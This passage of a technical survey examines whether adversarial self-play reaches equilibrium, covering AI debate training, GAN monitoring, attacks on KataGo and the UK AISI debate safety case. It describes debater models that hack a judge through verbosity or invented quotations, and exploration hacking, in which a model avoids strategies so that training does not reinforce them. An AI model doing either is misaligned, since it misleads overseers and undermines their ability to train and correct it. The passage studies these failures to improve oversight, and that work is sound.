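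Selection for persuasiveness can reward a critique that contains an error, as one programming example shows. A wrong solution used a simple formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree. A weak critique failed to find an error and left the solution with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique cut that chance to zero by testing a tree with two leaves attached to the starting point, where the formula gives 6. The critique gave the true value as 4. The true value is 5, so the counterexample was still valid, and the judge sided with the critique despite its arithmetic error.

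Best-of-$n$ cannot cycle, because neither player keeps updating in response to the other. The hacking in this experiment therefore came from the judge's errors, not from two-player dynamics. Training can develop a trick that works on all questions, whereas best-of-$n$ cannot, because it selects afresh for each one. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from an answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

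A frozen critic may also be adequate at first but become less useful as the solver adapts. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a code generator against a critic that proposes a test case. The critic is rewarded only if an external validator confirms that the code fails the test. With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. With a critic that trained along with the generator, it stayed above 39%. The generator's final scores on a standard coding test differed less, at 93.3% against 92.1%.

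This comparison is cleaner than the one with the API critics because it changes only whether the critic learns. It also shows that a learning critic does not necessarily dominate when false attacks earn no reward. But the validator has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues used random verdicts in a related task, writing factual biographies, the generator was slightly less accurate after training than before.

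A critic must also have information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training, found that a critic helped in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic could classify answers better than the judge could alone and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In the Gemini experiment, the policy started slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so an untrained Bob may have had little to add.

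### Judge hacking and the four outcomes

The failures in these experiments mostly resemble collapse, one of the four outcomes called instability. One player finds a style of argument that wins regardless of the truth, and its behavior narrows to that style. Nothing in the published results looks like rotation around an equilibrium or movement away from one, but only Kenton and colleagues report testing for the kind of cycling described above.

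If long, emphatic critiques always win, the players may even be at an equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors with the bad referee. Extragradient or optimistic updates would not help, because they move the players toward the equilibria of the game as the judge scores it.

Bob's judge hacking may not ruin the result, because Kenton and colleagues discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defense attorney, who is allowed to argue a weak case as long as the process produces sound verdicts. On this view, debate training can succeed without an honest critic, and perhaps without an equilibrium, if correct solutions keep earning more reward than incorrect ones.

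### Are word limits a form of damping?

A word limit is more like weight clipping in GANs than like a gradient penalty. It removes some of Bob's options, just as weight clipping caps the discriminator's slope, and weight clipping does not make the Dirac-GAN converge. A gradient penalty also restrains the attacking player, but it adds a pull toward equilibrium that a word limit lacks.

In the $xy$ game, suppose player $y$ can choose only numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, and the players start at distance 1 from the equilibrium. With small steps, the cap soon brings them closer, but they then keep circling at a distance of about 0.2. A quadratic penalty on $y$ would instead bring them to the equilibrium. If debaters did cycle, a word limit might therefore keep the cycles small without ending them.

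The word limit seems to have helped for another reason: it removed the long critiques that exploited the judge's bias toward verbosity. In effect, it changed the rules of the game. If the error in a solution takes more than 150 words to explain, the limit can also remove the critique that an honest Bob would need. An $R_1$ penalty, by contrast, leaves the equilibrium in place if the generator can match the data.

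Giving Alice a rebuttal restrains Bob without shortening the critique further. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. With a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and Alice was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. Her rebuttals also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against Bob. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

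Another option is to use several judges, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* proposes. This could make it harder for a debater to win by exploiting one judge model's systematic errors.

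## Tests of whether finished self-play systems reached equilibrium

Two players who train against each other can split their games evenly whether they are improving, cycling or not changing at all. The table describes four training runs in rock-paper-scissors. In each run, the two players always have the same strategy as each other, so neither has an advantage.

| Strategy of both players during training | Average result | Exploitability |
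| --- | --- | --- |
| Always rock | Even | 2 throughout |
| Always rock, then always paper, then always scissors, and round again | Even | 2 throughout |
| Always rock, then 60% rock and 20% each of the others, then an even mix | Even | 2, then 0.8, then 0 |
| An even mix | Even | 0 throughout |

Results against outside opponents can also mislead. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, and matched it against a strategy very close to equilibrium, which won only 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing on average, but it may not win much against a weak opponent. For example, choosing each move equally often in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock.

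### Exact calculation in small games

In a small game, a computer can calculate the exact best response to a strategy by working through every possible sequence of play. This takes about 30 microseconds in Leduc poker. It is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and impossible in practice in Go, which has about $10^{170}$.

Even an exact measure of exploitability can be a poor guide to how well a program plays. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy.

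### A new opponent against a frozen player

Freezing one player turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so a developer can train a new opponent solely to beat that player. If $x$ is the frozen player, $\hat y$ the trained opponent and $f$ the opponent's payoff, then

$$f(x,\hat y)\le\max_y f(x,y)$$

The result is therefore only a lower bound on what a best response would earn. In Leduc poker, where the true value is known, Timbers and colleagues trained neural-network opponents that found 86% of the exploitability of a random player and 93% of that of a trained agent. Their method took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation. In chess and Go, it used 68 specialized AI chips for a day.

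The gap can be much larger in big games. In chess, the new opponent learned to beat an early checkpoint of a self-play program but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game against the later checkpoints by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The self-play program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5, so the opponent's failure did not mean that the program was close to unbeatable.

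The outcome also depends on how the developer sets up the search. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended reinforcement-learning agents with 432 settings of one attack method. The settings that worked best against one agent were mostly different from those that worked best against another, so a developer has to tune the attack again for each agent.

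Testing a system against the opponent from its original training run takes less compute than training a new opponent, but may miss more weaknesses. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a language model learned to refuse harmful requests by training against an attacker model. That attacker succeeded in 11.3% of the final tests, while the best attack method from outside the training run succeeded in 25.3%.

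### Cross-play between distant checkpoints

Cross-play matches saved checkpoints of the two players against each other, so it needs no further training. With 20 checkpoints of each player, there are 400 pairings. If an old checkpoint beats a recent one that had beaten the old checkpoint's successors, the players may be cycling. Checkpoints have to be far enough apart to show this, so the 5% spacing in the debate experiment could miss a slow cycle.

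Testing the final checkpoint against earlier ones can miss weaknesses to strategies that never appeared in training. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players gradually move from "always rock" to "always paper". The final checkpoint beats every earlier one, which looks like steady progress, but its exploitability is 2 because scissors always beats paper. The test misses this because no checkpoint played scissors.

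### Duality-gap estimates for GANs

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, estimate the duality gap by looking for a better response for each player. They freeze the generator and train a copy of the discriminator against it, then freeze the discriminator and train a copy of the generator against it. The estimate is the difference between the two resulting values of the objective. They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and measuring the result.

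On small synthetic datasets, the estimate went to zero when training converged and was large or oscillated when the generator hopped between modes. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits settled on a single digit, the estimate was steady but above zero. On CIFAR-10, the estimate ranked four GANs in the same order as the Fréchet Inception Distance and took 27 seconds to compute, while the distance took 120.

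Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) found a serious weakness in the duality gap estimate in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*. The copies used to compute it start from the current weights. If training has stopped where both gradients are zero, the copies have no gradient to follow, and the estimate is zero even if a player could gain a lot by changing its weights. In their experiments, the estimate was close to zero for GANs that had collapsed or diverged. That conflicts with the single-digit result, so the estimate's reliability probably depends on where training stopped.

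They fix this by shifting the copies' weights slightly at random before training them. In the earlier game $f=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-y^2$, both gradients are zero at $(0,0)$, so the original estimate is 0. If the copy of player $x$ starts at 0.01 instead, 50 steps of size 0.1 take it to about 1.17, and the estimate rises to about 0.69. The true gap is infinite, because $x$ can lower $f$ without limit, but the estimate now shows that the point is not an equilibrium.

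A small shift does not help when a player is at a local optimum and the better response is far away, as with the follower in the game $f=0.2xy-\cos y$. Grnarova and colleagues also tried choosing the worst opponent from saved checkpoints. This avoids the extra training but, like cross-play, misses weaknesses that none of the available opponents exploit.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

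KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's network and trained opponents to beat it. These opponents could query the network to predict KataGo's replies, and they trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early and lose under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which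 takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

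The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker, forming a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that such cycles become rarer in real games as players get stronger.

If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the attacker plays each color equally often, a win rate of $w$ means that two copies of KataGo have an exploitability of at least $2(2w-1)$. For $w=0.97$, this is 1.88 out of a possible 2. Any program that plays Go imperfectly might lose every game to a perfect opponent, so high exploitability alone is not surprising. The winning strategy is more informative because it took so little compute to find and was simple enough for a person to copy.

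### Repaired Go programs

KataGo's developer then started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against a repaired version of KataGo examining 4,096 positions. A win rate below 50% gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. Still, amateurs can beat this attacker, so KataGo would be expected to win almost every game against it.

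Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough repairs by training new attackers against each repaired program.

| Program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate | Exploitability at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on hand-picked ring positions | 512 | 91% | 1.64 |
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% | 0.24 |
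| KataGo after nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% | 1.24 |
| A Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 1.12 |

The attacker in the first row used 6% as much computation as the program it beat, and the one in the third row used less than 5%. The first attacker found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, while the others used new versions of the ring.

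The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round program 81% of the time won only 4% of games when that program examined 4,096 positions. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even at 65,536 positions. No later work appears to report a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

The nine-round program also shows how cross-play can mislead. A new attacker found a winning strategy against it without training against the intermediate versions, even though the program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Later attackers also beat all the earlier versions of the program, so a cross-play table would suggest steady progress on both sides.

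The program did not become vulnerable to old attackers again, so this differs from the cycling of the $xy$ game. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, KataGo's developer suggests instead that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn the many ways they can arise. The developer expects any one attacker to exploit one or two flaws without discovering the rest. If so, a fix for one attacker's strategy leaves most of the flaws in place, and testing against a single trained opponent can reveal how serious a flaw is but not how many there are.

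The results in Go do not show that all self-play fails in this way. KataGo is trained to play strongly, without the kind of regularization toward equilibrium used in DeepNash. Tseng and colleagues list DeepNash among the methods that might be more robust.

### The equilibrium claim in the debate safety case

The debate safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, requires a developer to show that training reached an approximate global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues expect models to approach this equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play.

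The proofs do not support that expectation in general. Training also rewards good play in the $xy$ game, yet more simultaneous steps move the players farther from equilibrium. The known remedies rely on assumptions that neural networks violate, and learning from payoffs alone can be very slow. Debate training may still succeed, but that would have to be shown separately.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. They cite a result that Stackelberg equilibria can be computed efficiently when the game is small enough to write out as a table, but note that debate is not such a game. They also have no good evidence that training avoids getting stuck at a local optimum. They suggest diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence that training has converged at all. In a two-player game, however, rewards can be flat while the players cycle, as the rock-paper-scissors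 runs show.

According to UK AISI's 2025 research agenda, some reason is needed to believe that converged training implies an equilibrium, and learning theory provides one only when everything is convex.

### Training one debater further

Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce it. One test they propose is to freeze Alice, the debater who argues for an answer, and train her opponent Bob further. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, they would take this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

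This is the frozen-player test from Go, so a large fall in Alice's reward would prove that the debaters were not at equilibrium. It would not show why, because Bob might have found a real error in her arguments or a new way to fool the judge.

A steady reward is harder to interpret, because Bob may not have trained for long enough or may be stuck at a local optimum. If the two debaters are copies of one model, Bob may also avoid the same arguments that Alice avoids.

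Even when Bob's search is perfect, a system can pass the test without being at equilibrium. Suppose Alice always plays rock and Bob always plays paper. More training for Bob cannot lower Alice's reward, because she already loses every round. But she could raise her reward from −1 to 1 by switching to scissors, the kind of unexplored strategy the test is meant to detect. A developer would therefore also have to freeze Bob and train Alice further.

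The Go experiments suggest strengthening both halves of the test by using several new opponents with different starting points and settings, and reporting how much computation each used. Even then, the test could not confirm that a system meets the tolerance in the theorem for prover-estimator debate. In the earlier example, the tolerance allows neither player to gain more than about 0.00004, and a failed search puts no upper limit on what a better opponent could gain.

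No published debate run appears to have carried out the proposed test, which UK AISI listed as an open empirical problem.
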